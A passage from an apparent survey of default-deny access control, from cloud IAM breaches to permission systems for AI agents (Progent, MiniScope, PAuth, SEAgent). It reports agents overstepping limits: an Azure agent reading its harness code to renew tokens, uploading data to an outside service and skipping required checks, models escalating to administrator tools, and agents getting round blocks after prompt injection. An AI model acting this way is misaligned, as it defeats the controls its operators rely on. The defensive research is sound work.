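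Better messages help a great deal. Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators real access problems to solve, some with the original log messages and some with messages that identified the setting responsible. They made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also let them find the cause in about a third of the time. In a second experiment, 20 professionals and graduate students used a tool that suggested several fixes and showed what else each would permit. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% to 2.0%. Both experiments were small and used prepared problems, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

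More detailed messages could also help an attacker learn how a system is set up. The improved messages in the first experiment avoid most of this risk because they go to the server's log, which outsiders normally can't read.

Neither experiment involved cloud policies, where the same problem may be worse. AWS can refuse a request at any of the first four steps, and the cause may be a limit that the person asking can't see. In that case, widening the role's policy will give the role more access, but the request will still fail.

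### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder copied information about roughly 106 million customers and credit card applicants from the American bank Capital One. The intruder had gained access to a role belonging to a web application firewall, software that filters traffic to a website. Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that wildcards in the access rules exposed more than 700 buckets, the containers in which S3 stores files.

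The firewall's role did not need to read credit card applications to filter web traffic, but a policy allowed it to. AWS therefore treated the intruder's requests as legitimate, and its default of refusing unlisted requests did not block them. The same break-in would have done much less harm if the role could have reached only what the firewall needed.

Excessive permissions can turn a small intrusion into a large one, though they are seldom the only cause. In a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause.

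### Storage that owners opened by mistake

Capital One's files were not public, but many companies have published private files by accident. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues) lists eight leaks from 2017 to 2019 caused by mistakes in access settings. The largest exposed 198 million American voter records held by Deep Root Analytics, a political data firm.

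AWS (2022) says that S3 buckets "are and always have been private by default", so such leaks happened because owners opened them, perhaps to share files with a partner or to stop an error. S3 made this easy because, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains, it is one of the few AWS services that accept some anonymous requests. Owners could also set access through two separate systems, policies and older access control lists, which made it harder to see who could read what.

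In 2018 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides rules that would make a bucket public. It was on by default for buckets that people created through the AWS website, but not for those that programs created. On 5 April 2023 Amazon began turning the setting on, and access control lists off, for all new buckets, however customers created them. The change had reached every region by 28 April (AWS, 2023).

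AWS already refused unlisted requests, and the change made it harder to make a bucket public. An owner who wants a public bucket now has to turn off the block as well as write a rule that allows public access, so a single careless rule no longer exposes the files. Most customers never needed public buckets and had nothing to do. Those who needed them might have to update the scripts and templates that created them, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets*. Amazon left existing buckets as they were, as Microsoft later did with outbound access on existing Azure networks. This avoided breaking anyone's website, but buckets already open by mistake stayed open.

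### Removing permissions that nobody uses

AWS's Access Analyzer tool shows administrators when each identity last used its permissions, and it can also write a new policy from an identity's recent activity, as *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes. If a role has permission for every action on the company's rented servers but has only started and stopped them, the generated policy will allow only starting and stopping. This removes the main obstacle to writing a narrow policy, which was having to know in advance what the program needs. The tool can't narrow access to files in S3 this way, because it doesn't identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file.

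The generated policy may be too strict, because it covers only the activity AWS recorded. A job that runs once a year has about a one-in-four chance of running in any given 90-day period. If it doesn't run during the recorded period, the new policy will leave out its permissions and the job will fail the next time it runs. The log also doesn't show whether activity was necessary or unwanted, so if a program has been copying files it shouldn't, a policy written from the log will let it continue.

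Sonrai says that finding unused permissions takes seconds but removing them safely takes months, and that many security teams never find the time. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a person who removes a permission gets blamed if something breaks and gets little credit if the removal prevents an attack. Android could withdraw permissions from unused apps with little disruption because the phone's owner was there to answer a new prompt, whereas a cloud program running unattended has nobody to ask.

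Sonrai's own product tries to solve this by blocking unused sensitive permissions while leaving the identity in place. If a program later needs one, an employee can approve it by chat message. Sonrai reports that customers average six such requests every 90 days. If that is typical, the approvals add little work, because the service blocks only permissions that nobody had been using. A job that can't wait for approval would still need an exception.

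Reading the source code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta do, can find rare jobs that a log would miss, and developers can do it before a program first runs. The researchers tested reduced policies on 31 functions from four applications and found one function that the new policy had broken, because it made a call through outside code that the tool couldn't follow. The result is encouraging, but several functions had also failed under their original policies, so the test shows little about those. Combining source code analysis with logs would help, since each can find needs that the other misses.

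### Temporary credentials and data perimeters

A program can identify itself with a permanent key or with temporary credentials that it renews automatically. A leaked temporary credential soon stops working. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, found in data from thousands of customers that permanent keys were still common in 2026. Of the AWS users with such keys, 30% had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

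Organisations have made more progress with the automated systems that install new software. Among those that used GitHub's service for this with AWS, 54% relied entirely on temporary credentials, up from 37% in 2024. The figure was 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure.

Defaults seem to matter here too. Azure automatically creates permanent keys for its AI services, and 97% of the organisations that used those services kept that default. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, used its permanent keys. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an Azure key can exist without anyone using it, but the gap is large.

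Temporary credentials limit how long a thief has access, but not what the thief can reach in that time. Datadog notes that recent malware collects them along with permanent keys. A data perimeter adds a safeguard by refusing even valid credentials unless the request comes from a trusted account or network. In 2026, 55% of organisations had one somewhere in AWS, up from 40% a year earlier. Most wrote the rule for individual buckets. Only 2.3% used service control policies and 0.4% used resource control policies, although both types can cover every account at once.

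### Automated checks of policies

AWS also has a tool called Zelkova that checks policies by mathematical reasoning. To check whether anyone outside the company could read a certain bucket, for example, it turns the policy into a logical formula and searches for any possible request that would get through, rather than trying a few. It can therefore find an opening that nobody has used yet. But it checks only what an administrator asks it to check. It can't determine whether a firewall's role needs to read credit card applications, so somebody still has to decide what each program is for.

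Xiang and colleagues built P-DIFF to catch mistakes that people make in access rules after a system is running. It works out the rules from the system's access logs and alerts administrators when the rules seem to have changed, for example when strangers can open a folder that used to be private. The administrator then has to decide whether each change was intended. In tests with data from five real systems, P-DIFF detected between 86% and 100% of rule changes, and on average 89% of the changes it reported were real. It can reveal excess access that would normally go unnoticed, but only after someone has used that access, because a new permission doesn't show up in the log until then.

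## Permissions for agents' tools, and who writes them

AWS can write a narrow policy from a program's logs because most programs do similar work every month. An agent may answer a customer's email in the morning and pay an invoice in the afternoon, so someone has to write either broad rules in advance or narrow ones within seconds of the user's request.

### One email tool under five kinds of rule

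Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a late delivery, and the user's company wants the agent to reply only to addresses in the current thread. The harness can restrict the agent's email tool at five levels.

| Level | A rule at this level | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The model sees the sending tool only if the task involves a reply | Once it sees the tool, it can write to anyone |
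| Timing | The agent may send only after it has opened a thread | It can still write to anyone |
| Arguments | Every recipient, including those copied in, must be in the thread | The message can contain any text |
| Returned data | The reading tool returns this thread and no other email | The thread may contain a prompt injection |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that drafts the reply can read the thread but not send | The main agent may send a bad draft |

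Only the rule about arguments enforces the company's policy directly, and it has a gap because it accepts any new address that someone in the thread copies in. The harness could close the gap by freezing the list of addresses when the user makes the request. But if the customer then asks the agent to copy in a warehouse manager, the rule will block that address, which is a false denial.

The levels support each other. The company's rule allows the agent to reply to an attacker who is already in the thread, but if the agent can read only that thread, the reply can reveal little that the attacker hasn't seen.

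Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, focus on which tools an agent can see. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete, so their system hides them. It shows the sending tool once a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation, has established the recipient. In their tests, injections could not trigger hidden tools, and agents still finished the tasks that required those tools. The protection failed when an injected email could forge the confirmation. The harness also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, since a model might generate the name of a tool it hasn't been shown.

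*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which limits the permissions a coding agent can delegate to sub-agents. CapScope sets a limit for the whole task before the agent has read any of the project's files. When the agent starts a sub-agent, it proposes what the sub-agent may do, and CapScope narrows the proposal to stay within that limit. A prompt injection that later fools the main agent therefore can't give a sub-agent more access than the task started with.

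### Why agents get their users' access

Many agents reach a user's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the password. The service issues a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a group of operations. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a bank's scope can permit transfers but can't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. A user who wants that transfer has to permit all transfers or give up the task. Finer scopes would not help much, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient to define a scope for each, and an amount may depend on a balance at another bank.

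MCP servers add to the problem by offering many tools at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub's MCP server with an older type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, and it can use them in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools.

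In one reported attack on an agent with a broad access token, instructions hidden in a public project led the agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A newer type of token, limited to reading one project, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to write, and the task after that might involve a different project. Most people would rather keep one broad token than create a new narrow one several times a day.

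Some agents also request more access than they need, even when narrower scopes are available. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined nine of the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use to reach other services. They counted the methods (separate operations) that each connector's scopes allowed, then worked out the narrowest scopes that would support its tools. Six of the nine connectors had requested broader scopes than their tools needed.

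| Connector | Methods its scopes allowed | Methods under the narrowest scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only the ability to read email, but its scopes would also have let it change and delete email. Claude's connector for Google's files also had excess permissions, which came from an optional scope. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these settings since December 2025. Even the narrowest Gmail scopes allowed 32 methods, because Google decides how finely to divide access to Gmail.

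The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP projects created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share take actions instead of only fetching information.

### Rules an administrator fixes in advance

An administrator can write rules that apply to every task, such as a limit of $500 on any payment. These rules are predictable, and the harness enforces them whatever an email contains. But Sharma and colleagues note that under this limit, an agent whose user asked it to pay $100 could still pay $499. The administrator can't write a tighter limit without knowing what each user will ask for.

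Fixed rules therefore work best as outer limits, like the service control policies in AWS. They are also hard to write well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls hand-written policies for agents error-prone, even when tools check them for mistakes.

### When a model chooses the permissions

A model can choose permissions to match the user's request, but it may choose badly. Anthropic's August announcement describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The automatic reviewer blocked the role because it went far beyond the request.

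The announcement mentions no attacker or injection in this case. The administrator role would also have worked, so nobody would have had a reason to complain, as with a wildcard in a cloud policy.

Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of choice by giving five models a plan of the calls an agent would make and a list of which scopes permitted each call. They asked for the narrowest set of scopes that would permit the whole plan. Three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found it 70–83% of the time, and two open models 20–34% of the time. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly chose more permissions than the plan needed. Results were worse when a service's scopes overlapped or a plan involved several services. Stronger models have come out since. The incident at Anthropic shows that a more recent model can still make this mistake, but not how often.

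Telling a model to be more cautious may not be enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. A stricter instruction would reduce the excessive grants but probably make models leave out more of the permissions a task needs.

### Progent checks whether new rules are looser

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write the rules but limits how the model can change them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

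1. A model reads the request and the list of tools and writes the first rules. Here they allow one search, for an email from Alice with the right subject.
2. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches neither.
3. After the call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, which could contain an injection.
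4. If a change might be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.
5. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, Progent applies them at once. If they do, an approver has to accept them first.

Progent applies a proposed rule change automatically only when the current rules already allow every call that the new rules would allow.

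One task on Alice's list is to summarise her recent emails and post the summary to her Slack account. The agent now needs to read email and post to Slack, so the new rules are looser and require approval. When the agent finds that Alice's Slack name is "alice", Progent tightens the rule to permit messages only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes a rule that allows sending email, the solver classifies the rule as looser and passes it to the approver.

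The approver's job is hard because Alice's list and the injection both arrived by email and both led to a request for more access. The solver can detect that each request would loosen the old rules, but a person still has to decide which one the user wanted.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as they did without it.

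In these tests, the approver accepted every looser rule to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the whole improvement came from the rules the model wrote. This is encouraging about the model's rules, but the main results don't test the guarantee that makes Progent appealing. Even the first set of rules, with no later changes, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first rules and every looser one, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed such a review, so users would be asked for approval much less often than if they were prompted for every command.

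Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to fool. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, a smaller absolute reduction than with GPT-4o. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the rule-writing model, again with automatic approval, and found only a slight rise in the success rate.

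### MiniScope calculates the narrowest scopes

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to replace the model's choice of scopes with a calculation. The agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each call, using the services' public documentation, and then solves

minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ,

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows, and the selected scopes must together permit every call in the plan.

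For example, a plan might contain two calls. Scope A allows five methods, including the first call, and scope B allows six, including both calls. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would select both A and B, whose method counts add up to 11. MiniScope selects only B, which allows six. Overlaps like this are common, and 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of its scopes.

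When an agent needs a scope it does not already have, MiniScope prompts the user to approve it for one use, for the session or permanently. These checks make tasks take 1–6% longer.

MiniScope picks the narrowest permissions that the plan needs, but the plan comes from an agent that may have read a prompt injection. If a hostile email gets the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope will correctly determine that the agent needs permission to delete email and ask the user for it. The user then has to notice that the task doesn't require deleting anything. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on their habits. Zhu and colleagues did not test how often real people would catch a bad request, or run attacks against MiniScope.

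This way of scoring scopes also gives every method the same weight, so a scope that allows ten kinds of reading looks worse than one that allows two kinds of deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the related objection that there may be no single narrowest scope, because two scopes may both be sufficient while each allows something the other doesn't. A solver can still pick one by adding up the weights of the methods each scope allows, but whoever set the weights has decided which extra access matters less.

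### PAuth derives the exact call from the task

OAuth scopes can't restrict a payment's amount or recipient. Sharma and colleagues designed PAuth to restrict both by having each service work out for itself which calls the user's task implies. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
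2. At each bank, a model translates the task into a short program. This model has no access to emails or web pages, so an injection there can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts the calls that this bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the user's Citi card, equal to the balance divided by four, if the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature.
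5. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and passes on Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and calculates that the payment should be $300.

Chase pays $300 to the Citi card without asking the user again. If a prompt injection leads the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and referred them to the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run in their original wording without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out a detail or pointed to another document, as when a user asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. After the researchers filled in the missing details, all 100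 ran without interruption.

An exact comparison should catch a changed recipient every time, so the 634 refusals are less surprising than the 29 interruptions. People often give vague instructions because they want the agent to find out the details. PAuth can handle such instructions only if the user writes more, checks the agent's fuller version, or approves the call when it happens. Yang's extra sentence for automatic reviewers had the same drawback.

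PAuth also requires every service to run a model and to see the text of the user's task. Translating a task costs each service between $0.002 and $0.038. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run the checks in its own proxy for services that have not adopted PAuth, but the organisation would then have to trust that proxy with its access tokens.

### SEAgent follows data from one tool to the next

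A sequence of tool calls can be dangerous even when each call looks harmless on its own. An agent might be allowed to read the payroll file and to reply to a supplier, but it should not put payroll data in the reply.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, an access control system for agents. The people who deploy it label each agent, tool and database with security attributes, and write rules about the paths that information may take between them. The agent can't relax these rules. SEAgent records the paths information takes as the agent works, and when a path matches a rule, SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

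Their smart-home scenario shows why the path matters. A homeowner may open the front door through an agent, but guests may only leave messages. The owner asks the agent to read the messages, and one of them contains an instruction to open the door. A rule that checks only whose session it is would let the agent open the door, because the owner is allowed to. A rule about paths can block this, because the agent has just read a guest's message.

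No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, and on two others it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues report a very low rate of false denials in most tests. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart, had false-denial rates of up to 20% on tasks with several tools, and its task success fell by up to 34%. Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them, so SEAgent's results provide little evidence about incidents like the one with the billing role.

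### Which tests measured false denials

| System | Harmful calls that got through | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | Task completion about the same, no false-denial rate |
| Progent on ASB | 70.3% without it, 3.9% with it | Task completion about the same, no false-denial rate |
| PAuth, original wording | None of 634 without the user's approval | 29 of 100 tasks interrupted |
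| PAuth, fuller wording | None of 634 without the user's approval | No tasks interrupted |
| SEAgent | None | Task completion about the same, few false denials |
| MiniScope | Not tested | User confirms 18–60% of requests |

Progent's papers and tests thus don't report how often it refuses a call the task needed, the figure a company would most want before turning it on. Task completion is a poor substitute because Progent, like the automatic reviewers, tells the agent why it blocked a call, so an agent can be wrongly blocked several times and still finish. The user would notice only that the task took longer. Iyer and Babu define a measure for tasks that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed, but they tested it on their own benchmark.

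In all of these tests, the researchers knew the correct actions in advance. In ordinary use, a task often changes as the agent learns more, and rules based on the original request may then be too narrow.

### A budget for extra access

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent's access expands and contracts during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline. It can gain more access within an "envelope" that its owner has set, but each grant expires and draws on a budget that refills over time. Above the envelope is a ceiling, a set of permission combinations that the agent must never hold.

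A more powerful permission costs more. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, such as changing who has access. The cost also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the normal cost for more access, and an agent with two pays three times as much. The system refuses the third at any price. Giving up access to private data does not lower the multiplier within the same session, because the agent may still remember what it read.

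The model that plans the agent's work sees how much of the budget each kind of access uses, and can choose a route that uses less or return access it no longer needs. A 2004 report for American intelligence agencies proposed a similar system of risk tokens for people. Later designers worried that staff would find constant budgeting tiresome, which isn't a problem for a model. But staff had a reason to save their budget, because using it quickly could lead to an audit, and a model has no such reason unless its developers supply one.

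Nobody has tested elastic least privilege yet. The owner would still have to set the baseline, the envelope and the costs, so the scheme would change what the owner writes more than how much they write. Mistakes might be less serious, though, because excess access would expire. If an agent kept borrowing the same permission, the owner might also realize that the baseline was too narrow and consider adding the permission to it.

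### Microsoft's year with Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including those that create resources or change settings. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), two of the agent's engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, report four incidents from a year of running it, none of which involved an attacker.

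- The agent's temporary GitHub token expired during a test. It read the harness's source code, worked out how to request a new token, persuaded a researcher to complete the login, and saved the result for later use.
- It needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images. It found a free text-recognition service on the Internet and uploaded the picture there.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
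- It had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

Mehta and Agarwal conclude that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, and that "the environment is the policy". Neither an instruction in the prompt nor a check that the agent can modify can prevent this. They argue for letting the agent act freely inside a sealed environment and enforcing the limits from outside.

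Microsoft moved the harness and the platform's secrets out of the agent's reach. The agent's commands now run in a small virtual machine with default-deny outbound access. As in Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the machine supplies the real credentials, and programs inside hold only placeholders. The proxy accepts a placeholder only if the request matches the tool call, destination and operation that Microsoft's system approved. Each placeholder works once, and a placeholder issued for one code project doesn't work for any other, even on the same host, which avoids the main weakness of lists that name only hosts.

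These changes deal well with the first two incidents. The agent can no longer read the code that obtains its tokens, and the upload would fail. The password is harder to protect, because the agent came across it while reading files it was supposed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model sees it, but the filter can remove only what it recognises.

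Restrictions on the environment could not have prevented the shutdown without also preventing legitimate ones. The agent had permission to shut down machines, but its mistake was doing so without the last two checks. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval for changes and blocks deletions. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but crude, because restarting a test machine requires the same approval as restarting a critical one. Although Microsoft argues for restricting the environment, they are also building a separate reviewer to judge individual actions by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. They call this reviewer the least settled part of the design.

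When several people share one agent, there is a further risk that someone will use it to do what they could not do themselves. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking, and the agent may never have more authority than that person. If the agent lacks permission for an action, Microsoft's instructions let an administrator temporarily lend it their own permissions, but the action still fails if the administrator lacks the required permission too.

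Mehta and Agarwal give no figures for how often the new limits stop legitimate work or how many approvals people must still give. They describe two gaps that Microsoft recently closed. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool that skipped the check. In the other, the protocol could not detect when an MCP server expanded what it offered after Microsoft had accepted the server.

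## Where agents differ from packets, apps and scripts

A packet can't try another route after a firewall drops it. A phone app does only what its developer programmed, and a nightly script makes much the same requests every night. An agent decides what to do as it works, so default-deny has greater drawbacks for agents but also greater benefits.

### The argument for broad access

People give agents tasks whose steps they can't fully describe in advance. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out why a customer's order is late. The answer may be in the warehouse system, the courier's website or an old email, and the manager would have to do most of the job to find out which. An allowlist written beforehand contains only the steps somebody foresaw, so it is most likely to block the agent when the answer is somewhere unexpected.

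Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent has no fixed code to analyse, because in effect it writes a new program for each task. The task may also grow. An agent summarising one issue in a project may find that the issue depends on another, and summarise both. The user would probably be pleased, but a rule limited to the first issue would forbid summarising the second.

This weakens the case for a list fixed in advance. A busy agent makes many legitimate requests that no rule mentions, so any given unlisted request is unlikely to be harmful, and refusing them all would block a lot of legitimate work. But this is a stronger argument for letting an agent read data than for letting it change things. The manager's agent has to read from several systems but may not need to write to any of them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests approving limited exploration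 first and treating any further access as a separate request.

They also question whether a task has one fixed set of needs. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own computers, or fetch a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. If the outside plan is the only one on the table, all its permissions look necessary, and a system like MiniScope, which calculates the narrowest permissions for a given plan, would ask for them. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π that satisfies

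*A*(π) ⊆ *G*,

where *A*(π) is the access the plan requires and *G* is the access the user has already granted. A limit can then lead the agent to a less intrusive method, which no firewall rule could do for a packet. This works only if the agent responds to limits by choosing narrower methods.

### What agents do when a tool fails

Many agents do the opposite when a narrow method fails. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, such as enrolling a student in a course. Each task came with three tools that had ordinary privileges and three that had broader ones, such as an administrator's override. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. Each ordinary tool failed on its first call with a temporary fault, such as "service unavailable", but worked if the agent tried it again.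 The broader tools worked on the first call.

The researchers counted how often a model used a broader tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. The models most often used tools that gave them an administrator's authority or skipped a safety check.

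Models were much more likely to choose a broader tool after a call failed. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in five tasks, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two. In the enrolment task, another model received one "service unavailable" message and then used the administrator's tool to force the student's entry through.

These models broke no instruction, because the standard prompt allowed them to retry or try other tools, and the broader tools were available. The test made escalation attractive because the broader tools never failed, so it gives a poor estimate of how often agents escalate in ordinary work. The 11 models also don't include the strongest ones now available. But the test does show that some models won't choose the narrower tool on their own when both are on the allowlist.

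Telling the models to prefer low privileges and to retry before escalating helped, but less so after failures. General safety training hardly helped. It made one small model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but that model's use of broader tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another model's use rose. Training aimed at reducing the use of broader tools cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. The training tasks had the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on tasks designed differently.

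The simulated errors were faults, but agents also work around deliberate access blocks. Simon Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of notes on data theft through agents, describes a demonstration against Google's Antigravity code editor. Hidden instructions on a web page told the agent to collect the user's access keys. When the editor's file viewer blocked access to the file containing the keys, the agent reasoned that a shell command might work and used one to read the file.

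The OpenX advertising library in phone apps also got around a refusal, but a programmer had written that workaround in advance, whereas an agent can invent one during the task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions a much more serious incident in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

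An agent denied one tool may turn to another. This strengthens the case for default-deny, provided that the rule covers every route to the protected resource. It also makes false denials more harmful, since a mistaken refusal may push an agent to seek broader access than it would otherwise have sought.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned about combining three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions and follow them, sending the private data to the attacker. An email tool can supply all three by itself, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies.

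An administrator who checks an allowlist one entry at a time may find a good reason for each permission and still approve a dangerous combination. This problem is milder for phone apps than for AI agents. An app that can read the contacts list and use the Internet can send the contacts elsewhere, but a stranger can't normally make it do so by emailing the phone's owner, as they might with an agent that reads the owner's email.

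Willison recommends removing one of the three, and he thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI took a similar approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. An injection can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, but it has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode removes some functionality and suits people at elevated risk. For agents, unlike for most firewall buyers, default-deny is probably more valuable on outbound traffic than on inbound traffic.

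Access rules for agents still have to account for sequences of permitted actions. Anthropic's chat assistant could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the assistant had already opened. The rule was meant to stop attackers from getting the assistant to put private data in an address. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got around it. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to find its user's profile by spelling out the name. Each click followed the rule, but together the clicks gave the site's owner the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the assistant from following links on pages it had fetched.

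Willison also wanted more independent evidence than the test Anthropic commissioned before accepting that Claude Code's automatic reviewer had solved the problem. He imagined a project whose instructions tell the agent to run a package before the tests, supposedly to download model files but actually to steal data. He doubted that any reviewer could catch this, because the command looks like ordinary setup. Allowing connections only to a short list of hosts might still stop the package from sending the data out.

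### Permissions that add up across agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which may spread a dangerous combination of permissions across them. One agent may read customers' emails and write notes in a shared folder, while another reads the folder and can pay refunds. Neither agent's permissions look alarming on their own, but a customer's email might influence a refund through the notes.

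Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such chains before anyone deploys the agents. The first step is to measure how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1).

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0 and a department as 1. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. Two files whose smallest shared unit is a department are at most 0.25 apart, while two files that share only the company are at least 0.5 apart.

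Parisel then links one agent to another if their permissions span at least a distance the company has chosen, and if they can message each other or the first can write something the second reads. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes everything that the agents it can reach through these links may do. Parisel illustrates this theory with a worked example but doesn't test it in an experiment. A link doesn't prove that one agent could control another, and if most of a company's agents share one document store, nearly everything may look connected.

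Limits on amounts can add up in the same way. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent buy one item. The agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. A single agent can also buy twice if a purchase times out and it retries without knowing that the first attempt succeeded. Banks and shops avoid this by giving every attempt at a payment the same reference number, so they can recognise a repeat. But an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the order or using another shop, and then the reference number no longer matches. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it. A default-deny rule for each agent would not prevent either mistake, because each purchase is on the allowlist of the agent making it.

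### How CaMeL follows data through a task

A rule can permit an email to Bob, but whether the email does harm depends on its contents and on where the agent got Bob's address. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data by its source. Anything derived from the data keeps the label, and the system checks the label before the data leaves.

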